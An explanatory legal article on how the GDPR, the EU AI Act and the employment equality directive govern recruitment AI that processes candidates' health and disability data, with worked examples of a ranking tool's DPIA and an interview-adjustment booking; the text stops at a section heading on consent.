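# GDPR duties for recruitment AI that handles health and disability data

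## The two laws, the data they protect and the dates that apply

Employers in the European Union use software at most stages of hiring, including to choose who sees a job advertisement, sort applications, score interviews and book assessments. Much of this software handles information about candidates' health, such as an illness that explains a gap in a CV or a request for a sign-language interpreter. Two EU laws govern it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers the use of information about identifiable people. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, treats AI systems as products and sets strict requirements for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment. Those requirements apply to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027. A third, older law, the employment equality directive of 2000, forbids discrimination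 against disabled candidates, and its concept of disability differs from the GDPR's concept of health data.

### How the GDPR works

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A CV is personal data, and so is a score, such as 62 out of 100, that a program gives it. If an employer replaces a candidate's name with a number but can still link that number to her, the data is still personal. The regulation's term "processing" covers nearly anything done with personal data, including collecting, reading, ranking and deleting it.

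Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles for all processing of personal data. The employer must have a legal ground for using candidates' data, use the data fairly and tell candidates how it is used. It must collect data for a stated purpose and may not use it for an incompatible one. If a candidate sends a doctor's note to get extra time in a test, for example, the employer may not use the note to forecast her sick leave. The employer may also collect only the data it needs for the stated purpose, so a recruiter booking a step-free room needs to know that the candidate requires one, but doesn't need the diagnosis. The employer must keep the data accurate, protect it against loss and unauthorised access, and keep it in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. It must also be able to demonstrate that it does all this, which is known as accountability, so an employer without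 records can be in breach even if no candidate has been harmed.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds, or lawful bases, for processing personal data: consent, a contract (or steps towards one at the candidate's request), a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the candidate's interests do not outweigh. Processing an ordinary CV requires only one of them.

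For special-category data, a lawful basis alone is not enough. Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. It also prohibits the processing of genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health data, and data about sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition lifts only if a condition in Article 9(2) applies. Explicit consent and obligations under employment law are two such conditions, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in *What is special category data?*. The employer still needs a lawful basis as well, because recital 51 of the GDPR confirms that the general rules on lawful processing continue to apply. An employer may have a legitimate interest in filling a post quickly, and that is enough for reading work histories. But Article 9 contains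 no general exception for an employer's legitimate interests, so reading the medical details in the same application also requires an Article 9(2) condition.

The GDPR places duties on controllers and processors. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and in hiring it is usually the employer. The processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a software company does when it hosts applications and ranks them on the employer's instructions. The controller has most of the duties, but the processor has some of its own, including security. A software company that uses candidates' CVs for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

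The GDPR also lets member states adopt more specific rules on employment data, including recruitment data (Article 88), and add conditions for processing health data (Article 9(4)). The same question on an employer's application form may therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

### What counts as health data

Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care, which reveal information about their health status. Under Recital 35, this covers past, present and future health, including disease, disability, disease risk, medical history and treatment. The source of the information doesn't matter, so a diagnosis is health data whether it comes from a hospital or the candidate types it into a chat window.

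The leading illustration is *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01 Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), which predates the GDPR and did not involve hiring. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that referring to a person's state of health amounts to processing health data. At the end of 1998 Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, published web pages about herself and 18 parish colleagues. Alongside details of their work and hobbies, she mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. Lindqvist was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450), in part for processing sensitive data, and the Swedish court hearing her appeal referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

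The Court was applying the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but its holding also applies under the GDPR, whose definition is if anything more explicit. The holding does not depend on how serious the condition is or whether a doctor was involved. In a recruitment system, the equivalent of the injured foot is a recruiter's note such as "moved to Thursday, bad back" in a free-text field that wasn't designed for medical information, and Article 9 covers that note just as it covers a hospital report.

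### Disability in employment law

Directive 2000/78, the employment equality directive, prohibits disability discrimination in access to jobs and at work. It also requires employers to make adjustments ("reasonable accommodation") so that a disabled person can take part. The directive does not define disability, so the Court of Justice has had to define it, and has treated it as a narrower concept than health.

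The Court first tried to define "disability" in *Chacón Navas*, a 2006 case about a dismissal in Spain. It reasoned that the legislature had deliberately chosen a different word from "sickness", and that nothing in the directive protects workers as soon as they fall ill. To count as a disability, a limitation must be likely to last for a long time, according to the summary of the judgment on the legal research site Lexploria.

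The Court of Justice of the European Union's second attempt to define disability is the one that applies today. Danish law allowed an employer to dismiss someone on one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave within twelve months. Two employers used this rule to dismiss Ms Ring and Ms Skouboe Werge. Their union, HK Danmark, sued, arguing that the women were disabled and that the employers should have offered them shorter hours. By then the EU had ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and in *Ring and Skouboe Werge* (2013, Joined Cases C-335/11 and C-337/11) the Court interpreted the directive in light of the convention. It held that an illness, curable or incurable, can amount to a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that "in interaction with various barriers" may hinder the person's full and effective participation in working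 life on an equal basis with others. A person who can still do some work can meet this test. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether the two women did.

The Court also found that the 120-day rule itself was not direct discrimination, because it applied to everyone alike. But a disabled worker has the additional risk of illnesses connected with her disability, so she reaches 120 days more easily, and that disadvantage needs to be justified. A program that marks down every unexplained gap in a CV works in much the same way.

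Health data and disability overlap a good deal but are not the same. If a candidate breaks her wrist and asks to postpone a typing test by a month, her message is health data, and the employer needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition to store it. Her wrist will heal, so she almost certainly has no disability in the directive's sense and no right under it to the later date, though a sensible employer will offer it anyway.

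Another candidate has had severe arthritis in both hands for years and tells nobody. She sits the same timed test and fails. She may well be disabled, and the test may be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. But the employer's file contains only her name, time and mark, and nothing about her health. These are ordinary personal data, at least until a person or a program infers something about her hands from them.

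A record of a candidate's weight is very likely health data whether or not the weight hinders her at work, but obesity is a disability only where it causes a long-term limitation of the kind described in HK Danmark's case. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out this rule on obesity in *Case C-354/13* (2014), after Karsten Kaltoft lost his job with the Danish municipality of Billund and his union argued that his weight was the reason. The Court also found no general principle of EU law against discrimination on grounds of obesity.

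An employer therefore has two separate questions to answer, and the answers can conflict. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, examine the problem under UK law, which in both fields derives partly or wholly from EU law. They point out that data protection law limits how far an automated decision about a person may use their disability status, while equality law may in practice require the decision to take that status into account. The conflict is real but easy to overstate, because adjusting an interview usually requires knowing the candidate's needs, and much less often her condition.

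### The AI Act as product law

The GDPR applies to personal data whatever technology is used to process it, so it covers a spreadsheet of candidates' illnesses as well as a neural network. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI as a product, using the method the EU already applies to toys and lifts. Before selling the product, the maker must check it against legal requirements, declare that it conforms and affix the CE marking. Public authorities enforce the rules once products are on the market.

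The two laws therefore define different roles. Under the amended AI Act, a provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system under its authority. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text with the changes marked. A software company that sells a screening tool is a provider, and the employer that buys and uses it is a deployer. An employer that writes its own tool and uses it is both. Neither role depends on who is controller or processor under the GDPR, so an organisation's role under each law has to be worked out separately.

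The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. The uses that can make a system high-risk are listed in Annex III, where point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The provider of such a system must, among other things, manage its risks, control the quality of the data it learns from, document how it works, build in automatic event logging and make human oversight possible. The provider of a recruitment tool normally carries out the conformity check itself, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that call for an outside body. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and retain the logs it controls.

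The European Commission's published examples for point 4(a) include a program that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5". Although recruiters can overrule the program, the Commission classes it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. The Commission mentions the exclusion of disabled candidates as one of the risks.

In another of its examples, a program that books interviews and lets candidates ask for sign-language interpretation or a longer slot falls outside the high-risk rules because its task is purely logistical. It may well hold more disability data than the ranking tool does, so a low-risk label under the AI Act does not indicate what the GDPR requires.

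### The timetable after July 2026

The high-risk rules were to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment. AI systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, have until 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

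The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Other parts of the Act already apply, including Article 4a, on using special-category data for bias testing. Most of the prohibitions in Article 5, including the ban on inferring people's emotions in the workplace, have applied since 2 February 2025.

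Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027 only if those systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. Operators include the employers using the systems. Recital 39 adds that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reaches the market. A vendor that sells a ranking tool to one employer in October 2027 can therefore still sell the same tool to others in 2029, free of the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same.

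Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A municipality that screens applicants with a tool from 2026 therefore has a fixed deadline, while a private company using an identical product sold on the general market may never have one.

| Recruitment system | When the high-risk rules apply |
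|---|---|
| First unit on the market on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| First unit earlier, design unchanged | Not at all, unless intended for public authorities |
| First unit earlier, significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 | From the change |
| First unit earlier, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Much will depend on what counts as a significant change of design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the trigger as "substantial modification". But the Act defines that term elsewhere as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and Article 111(2) uses different words. The recitals do not settle the question, which matters to a vendor that retrains its ranking model every month.

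None of this postpones the GDPR, which already applies in full to every recruitment tool that handles personal data, whether old or new, high-risk or not. It will continue to apply to the tools that Article 111(2) exempts from the AI Act. The employment equality directive also applies, through the national laws that implement it. Until December 2027 these are the main EU rules on how a hiring tool may treat a candidate's illness or disability, and they may remain so for years afterwards for unchanged older tools used in the private sector.

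### How the laws fit together, and who enforces them

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. The Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, without prejudice to the Act's own Article 4a and Article 59 (on certain public-interest projects in supervised test environments). Outside those two provisions, an employer cannot rely on the AI Act as permission to use health data. A tool with a valid CE marking can still be unlawful to use if the employer has no condition under Article 9 of the GDPR for processing the data it takes in. An employer can also process the data lawfully while the tool itself fails to comply with the AI Act.

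Each law has its own scale of fines. Each maximum fine below is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Law | Kind of breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Principles, lawful basis, Article 9, candidates' rights | €20 million or 4% |
| GDPR | Other duties of controllers and processors, such as security | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
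| AI Act | Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act | Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. The GDPR has no such provision. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 under the AI Act for neglecting its duties as a deployer, but in theory up to €20 million under the GDPR for using health data without an Article 9 condition. Real fines on small firms are a small fraction of that, because the GDPR requires every fine to be proportionate. Even so, a small employer's exposure is greater under the GDPR. If the same conduct breaches both laws, an authority setting a fine under the AI Act must take into account any fines that other authorities have already imposed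 for that conduct.

Independent national supervisory authorities, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission, enforce the GDPR. Candidates can complain to them and can also sue for compensation. The AI Act relies on national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for some systems. It supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that do not include recruitment. It also supervises systems integrated into the very large online platforms that the EU has designated. If a model developer sells its own hiring assistant, the AI Office supervises the developer, and the employer that uses the assistant answers to its national market surveillance authority. Both answer to data protection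 authorities for the personal data in the product.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires, where they need it for their work. They get it from the market surveillance authority, which must if necessary obtain it from the provider or the deployer. This could matter a good deal to a candidate like the one with arthritis, who knows that she failed a test but cannot find out how other disabled people did.

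## Buying a candidate-ranking tool: who is responsible and what must be assessed first

Suppose a retailer that receives 4,000 job applications a year wants to buy a ranking tool like the one in the European Commission's "top 5" example. The tool takes in CVs, skills, education, past placements and what the Commission calls "cognitive, social and emotional competencies". It can compare applicants with records of past hiring, and it gives them scores or labels such as "low fit". Before uploading any real CVs, the retailer needs to know which AI Act rules cover the product and who is responsible for the data, and it has to complete a written risk assessment.

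### Whether the tool is high-risk

The example comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, and the Commission may still reword its examples. Even the final guidelines will not be binding because, as the Commission acknowledges, only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The draft status makes little difference for a ranking tool, since the Act itself settles how such a tool is classified.

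The test for whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act starts from its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider offers it. Software sold for filtering and evaluating applicants falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, even if the vendor promises that a recruiter will always make the final decision. The European Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

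A listed system can be exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) of the AI Act if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The register check and the audit in the table are the Commission's examples.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | A recruitment tool that could meet it | Why the ranking tool does not |
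|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checks a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register | It judges how well each person suits the job |
| (b) Improves the result of finished human work | Polishes the wording of a recruiter's interview report | No recruiter has assessed the applicants yet |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions | Audits old hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | It assesses current applicants |
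| (d) Prepares for an assessment | Translates applications before a recruiter reads them | Its ranking is itself an assessment |

A vendor's best option is condition (d), under which it could argue that the ranking is only preparation for a recruiter, who then reads the applications and decides. The Commission considers the ranking a primary input to the decision, but a vendor might dispute that where an employer's recruiters read every application.

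Under the last sentence of Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, so disputing that classification would be pointless. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their performance at work. A job-fit score clearly meets this definition. The Commission applies the rule to a background-check tool that sorts applicants into "low", "medium" and "high" risk, partly on unexplained employment gaps.

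Software that only organises CVs is exempt from high-risk classification. In the Commission's example, the program recognises the information in incoming CVs and files it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d), where one would expect (a). The error doesn't affect the exemption, and the law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example under (a).

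However, the Commission classes a tool as high-risk if it searches job boards and an agency's own CV database against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The main difference from the CV organiser is that this tool selects candidates. Even adding a "best match" button to a CV organiser removes its exemption, because the software then begins to evaluate people.

A vendor also cannot avoid the rules by selling the CV organiser and the scoring engine as separate modules. The European Commission would treat components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, except for any component that is genuinely separable and does not affect the result. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the product reaches the market, and a buyer would benefit from asking for a copy.

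### Who is responsible for the applicants' data

Under the GDPR, the retailer is the controller, and a vendor that only hosts the tool and scores applicants on the retailer's instructions is a processor. A processor may choose technical details, such as the type of server, but not what the scores are for or how long to keep the CVs.

If the vendor uses the CVs for a purpose of its own, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller for that use. The usual purpose is training the next version of the product it sells to all its customers, for which thousands of CVs and a record of who got the job are useful. A vendor that trains on the CVs needs its own lawful basis. It also needs an Article 9 condition, because some of the 4,000 applications will mention a disability or an illness. The retailer needs a lawful basis for giving the vendor the CVs and has to tell applicants about it.

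If the vendor instead adjusts a model on the retailer's instructions and uses the adjusted model only for that retailer, it can remain a processor. Cases in between are harder, such as a vendor that fixes the scoring criteria for all its clients and lets none of them change anything. The label in the contract does not determine the vendor's role. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in audits of recruitment tools that some vendors had wrongly described themselves as processors.

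The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, also calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is controller, joint controller or processor when several organisations help build a training dataset. This is the approach in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft. The guidelines concern data collected from the internet, but the same definitions of these roles apply to CVs.

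A second reform package, the Digital Omnibus, could loosen the rules on training by amending the GDPR itself. According to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, it would let AI providers rely on a new exemption for "residual" special-category data when they develop and operate AI, under specific conditions. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in late October 2026 (Fazlioglu, 2026, *EU AI Act*), so a vendor cannot rely on the exemption yet.

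None of this affects who is the provider and who is the deployer. Those roles depend on the product rather than the data, so a vendor can be a provider without seeing any applicant's CV.

| Arrangement | Roles under the GDPR | Roles under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the tool and ranks on the retailer's instructions | Retailer is controller, vendor is processor | Vendor is provider, retailer is deployer |
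| Vendor also trains its product on the CVs | Vendor is in addition a controller for the training | No change |
| Retailer runs the tool on its own servers, out of the vendor's reach | Retailer is controller, vendor has no role | No change |
| Retailer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | Retailer is controller, chatbot company's role depends on its terms | Retailer probably becomes provider as well as deployer |

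A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for recruitment is not a high-risk system under point 4(a). But under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a chatbot to score every applicant may not realise that it could therefore have to produce the technical documentation and carry out the conformity check that it would otherwise have left to a vendor.

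### What the processor contract must contain

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so the retailer has to examine the vendor before signing. The written contract must describe the processing, including its duration, its purpose and the types of data. Because this tool reads whole CVs, the contract should list health data, and a standard form that lists only "contact details and work history" would be inaccurate. Article 28(3) also prescribes eight terms.

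| Required term | What it means for a ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Documented instructions | The vendor scores applicants for the retailer's vacancies and does nothing else with their data |
| Confidentiality | Every member of the vendor's staff who can open a CV has a duty to keep it secret |
| Security | Protection matches the sensitivity of files that contain health details |
| Sub-processors | The vendor engages a cloud host or a language-model company only with the retailer's written authorisation, and on the same terms |
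| Applicants' rights | The vendor helps the retailer find, correct or delete a person's CV and score |
| Help with the controller's other duties | The vendor assists with security, breach notices and the DPIA |
| End of the contract | The vendor deletes or returns the data, as the retailer chooses |
| Proof | The vendor supplies evidence of compliance and allows audits |

A clause that lets the vendor use the data "to improve our services" conflicts with the first of these terms, unless the improvement is part of what the retailer has instructed. The retailer should remove the clause or openly treat the vendor as a controller for that use. In either case, the retailer remains responsible for its choice of tool, because a contract with a processor does not transfer the controller's duties.

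### Why the tool needs a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One case it lists is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, used as the basis for decisions that significantly affect them. Losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and a program that scores 4,000 people by a fixed method evaluates them systematically. The duty applies even if a recruiter is involved, because Article 35 does not require the decision to rest solely on the automated evaluation.

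Guidance adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2017 leads to the same result. It lists nine signs of high risk, and any two together usually make a DPIA necessary. A ranking tool has several of these signs, including scoring people, handling sensitive data and working on a large scale.

As the controller, the retailer is responsible for the DPIA and cannot leave it to the vendor, although the vendor must help. The retailer must carry out the DPIA before processing begins, which means before even a two-week trial if the trial uses real applications. If the retailer has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice.

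Employers may use their own format instead of the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), as the EDPB explains in *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. However, the national authorities plan to adopt the template as their only one or to make their own compatible with it. The EDPB adopted the first version in March 2026 and took comments until 9 June. The law firm Hayes Solicitors, in *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, reports that the board was then reviewing the comments. The EDPB already encourages organisations to use the draft.

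### The four parts, applied to the ranking tool

Article 35(7) sets out the minimum content of a DPIA. The retailer has to begin with a systematic description of the processing and its purposes. This description follows an application from the web form to the vendor's servers, the score and the recruiter's screen, and names everyone who handles the data along the way. It should state that the tool will process health data even though nobody asks for any, because applicants explain gaps in their work history and mention the support they need. The EDPB's template has a heading for secondary or compatible uses, where the retailer should record that the vendor wants to train on the CVs.

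Next, the retailer must assess necessity and proportionality, and justify using the tool instead of simpler methods. If the job requires a forklift licence and weekend availability, two questions on the application form may cut 4,000 applications to 600 without profiling. If the retailer still wants a ranking, it has to justify each input. It may need work experience, but it hardly needs a score for "emotional competencies" to hire night-shift shelf stackers. It must also identify its lawful basis and, for the health data, an Article 9 condition.

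The third part of the DPIA assesses the risks to applicants. The GDPR refers to rights and freedoms in general, and its recitals list discrimination among the harms, so a DPIA that covers only hacking and leaks is incomplete. Two risks in particular affect disabled applicants.

One risk is that the tool penalises career breaks caused by illness. A warehouse manager stopped work for fourteen months because of multiple sclerosis and now works part-time. If the retailer's recruiters used to prefer unbroken full-time careers, a model trained on their decisions will score her lower, even if her illness appears nowhere in the data. Stopping the tool from counting gaps may not be enough, because a model that reads employment dates can infer the gap, and one that counts years of experience penalises it indirectly. The retailer should therefore have the vendor restrict the score to skills that the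 job needs, and test the tool before launch with pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. Recruiters should also read a sample of low-ranked applications, because they won't find candidates the tool has wrongly ranked low if they look only at the top five.

The other risk arises when the ranking includes the result of an online test. A blind applicant uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, and runs out of time with half the questions unanswered. He scores 38 out of 100, and the ranking tool treats the score as a measure of his ability. The retailer's remedy is to tell all applicants, before the test, how to ask for another format. It also needs a way to enter the alternative result or leave the test out of that applicant's ranking. This is worth trying out beforehand, since a program may read a missing mark as zero. Staff only have to enter which result the tool should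 use, not the reason, so the request itself can stay outside the tool.

The last part of the DPIA sets out the measures against these risks and how the retailer will demonstrate compliance. "Human oversight" is too vague to count as a measure, but an authority can check an entry stating that two named recruiters will read 50 low-ranked applications each month and can suspend the ranking if they find a pattern. Where appropriate, the retailer must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. A disability organisation, for example, may well notice the screen-reader problem before the retailer's lawyers do. The retailer must review the DPIA when the risk changes, for instance when the vendor replaces the model.

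### What the vendor's instructions contribute

An employer that has only seen a sales demonstration cannot write most of the DPIA. Article 26(9) of the AI Act addresses this by requiring deployers to use the provider's instructions for use when they carry out the assessment. Under Article 13, those instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people it is meant to be used on. If the vendor reports accuracy for men and women but not for disabled applicants, the employer knows it has to test that itself or ask for the figures.

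The vendor's instructions do not replace the retailer's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The vendor can describe how the model generally behaves, but it doesn't know that this retailer feeds the model results from a timed test, or that the retailer's recruiters never scroll past the fifth name.

The AI Act's duty to supply instructions starts on 2 December 2027, and may never apply to a tool that was already on the market by then and keeps its design. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. An employer that buys before December 2027 can get the information in two other ways. The GDPR already obliges the processor to assist with the DPIA, taking into account the information it has. The employer can also write the contents of Article 13 of the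 AI Act into the purchase contract, most easily before it signs.

### When the employer must consult the authority

Most employers never send their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to anyone. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, the controller must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain despite the measures it can reasonably take. It must do so before processing starts.

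Suppose the paired CVs show that a career gap lowers an applicant's score by 15 points out of 100, and the vendor cannot correct this. If the retailer can switch off the ranking and use the software only to search CVs, it removes that risk and does not need to consult the data protection authority about it. If it wants to keep the ranking, it must consult the authority and wait. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would breach the GDPR. It can take six more weeks for a complex case, and may pause these periods while it waits for information. It can also prohibit the processing. Even after consultation, a tool that unjustifiably disadvantages disabled applicants remains unlawful under employment law.

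### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act separately requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

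The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems generally to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The final text covers only public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. A municipality that ranks applicants must therefore carry out the assessment, but a retailer need not, because recruitment is not one of the listed uses. A bank has to assess its credit-scoring system but not its hiring tool. A private hospital that ranks nurses is probably bound under the wording of Article 27, because the duty depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is, and the recitals count health care among public services.

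The retailer still has to consider discrimination in its DPIA, so the exemption matters less than it may seem. The procedure differs more, because a public employer has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment and use the official template once it is final. The Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). An accompanying notice explains which deployers the duty will cover when it and the other high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

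A municipality doesn't have to write everything twice, because the amended *Article 27* allows the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to cross-reference the DPIA or include the relevant parts of it. Some organisations have combined the two assessments. DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* covers whether each assessment is necessary, separately, before it covers the risks.

### The missing joint guidelines

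The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that an EU official said in March 2026 that the guidelines would not be delayed for the amendments to the AI Act, and that a draft was due within months. The amendments have since become law, but no draft had appeared by early December.

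Most of what is known about the guidelines comes from Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer who spoke at a conference in Dublin. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, reports that they will address transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could also confirm that one document may serve as both DPIA and fundamental rights impact assessment. Pažereckaitė added that an organisation that needs the fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a DPIA too, but one that needs a DPIA may not need the fundamental rights assessment. The retailer, for example, needs only a DPIA. That duty comes from the GDPR alone, and the retailer has no reason to wait for the guidelines before starting.

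## A candidate asks for an adjusted interview: the lawful grounds for using disability data

A deaf woman applies to an insurance company in Cologne for a job handling claims. The insurer invites her to an interview and sends a link to a scheduling tool. She writes in the box for accessibility needs that she is deaf, needs a German Sign Language interpreter and would like 30 extra minutes. The tool finds a time when she, the two interviewers and an interpreter are free, books it, and sends reminders a few days before.

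The candidate gave the insurer her disability data so that it could adjust her interview, and the insurer wants to use the data for that purpose. It still needs both a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition. It has both, and does not need to rely on her consent for either.

### Outside the high-risk rules, inside the GDPR

The insurer's tool works much like the interview scheduler that the European Commission places outside the high-risk rules under Article 6(3)(a) of the AI Act. That provision exempts narrow procedural tasks, and the Commission applies it because the scheduler has no function that helps select candidates.

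That classification depends on what the tool does, whereas the GDPR applies because of the data the tool holds. The candidate's message is health data, and would be even without the word "deaf", because a request for a sign-language interpreter reveals nearly as much. The insurer is the controller and needs a processor contract with the vendor. It must also tell candidates what the box is for and who will read their answers. It may also need a DPIA, because the tool can involve both sensitive data and data about vulnerable people, including employees, which the EU authorities' 2017 guidance lists among the signs of high risk.

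A tool that only handles logistics can still affect who gets the job. If the interpreter isn't free for three weeks, the tool will give the deaf candidate a later slot than everyone else, and the manager may have offered someone the job by then. The insurer can prevent this by waiting until all the interviews are finished before it decides.

### The duty to adjust

Article 5 of Directive 2000/78 requires employers to take appropriate measures, where needed in a particular case, to enable a disabled person to have access to, participate in or advance in employment. An employer may refuse a measure only if it would impose a disproportionate burden. Under the recitals, this depends on the cost, the employer's size and resources, and any public funding it could obtain. An interpreter for a 90-minute interview costs perhaps a few hundred euros, which would hardly be a disproportionate burden for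 an insurance company.

The duty requires the insurer to give the candidate an interview that she can follow, but not to hire her if she cannot do the essential parts of the job. Binns and Kirkham, writing about UK law, describe this duty as a special protection for disabled people, in addition to the general prohibitions on direct and indirect discrimination. Giving every candidate the same one-hour interview with no interpreter would therefore not be enough.

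A directive binds member states rather than private companies, so the insurer's own obligation has to come from German law. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has no general clause on adjustments. In 2013 the Federal Labour Court derived a duty to make adjustments from a Civil Code provision that requires the parties to a contract to respect each other's interests, which it interpreted in light of the directive. That case concerned an existing employee, but the Civil Code imposes the same requirement on people negotiating a contract, so the duty should also cover interviews.

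### Four possible lawful bases

Four of the six lawful bases in Article 6 could plausibly cover the booking. The choice of basis affects what the candidate can do later.

| Lawful basis | Does it cover the interpreter? | Can the candidate stop the processing? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only if she is free to refuse, which is doubtful | Yes, by withdrawing consent |
| Steps before a contract, at her request | Yes | No right to withdraw or object |
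| Legal obligation | Yes, if national law imposes the duty to adjust | No right to withdraw or object |
| Legitimate interests | Yes for the insurer, no for a public authority performing its tasks | She can object, and the insurer must then show compelling grounds |

Legal obligation is the lawful basis that fits best, because the insurer cannot provide an interpreter without recording that the candidate needs one. Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the obligation to be based in EU or national law, to serve a public interest and to be proportionate. Recital 41 adds that the legal basis should be clear and its application foreseeable. A duty that judges have derived from a general clause of the Civil Code is weaker on this point than one written into a statute.

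A German employer that is worried about this can instead rely on the legal basis for steps taken at a person's request before a contract. The candidate applied for the job and asked for the interpreter, so the insurer is acting at her request. This basis would not cover a search of her social media accounts that the insurer made on its own initiative.

As a private company, the insurer could also rely on legitimate interests, but it would have to weigh its interests against the candidate's and record the result. It gains little by doing so, because it already has a legal duty to make the booking. A public employer can rely on its public task where national law gives it one that covers recruitment.

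### Why regulators distrust consent from applicants

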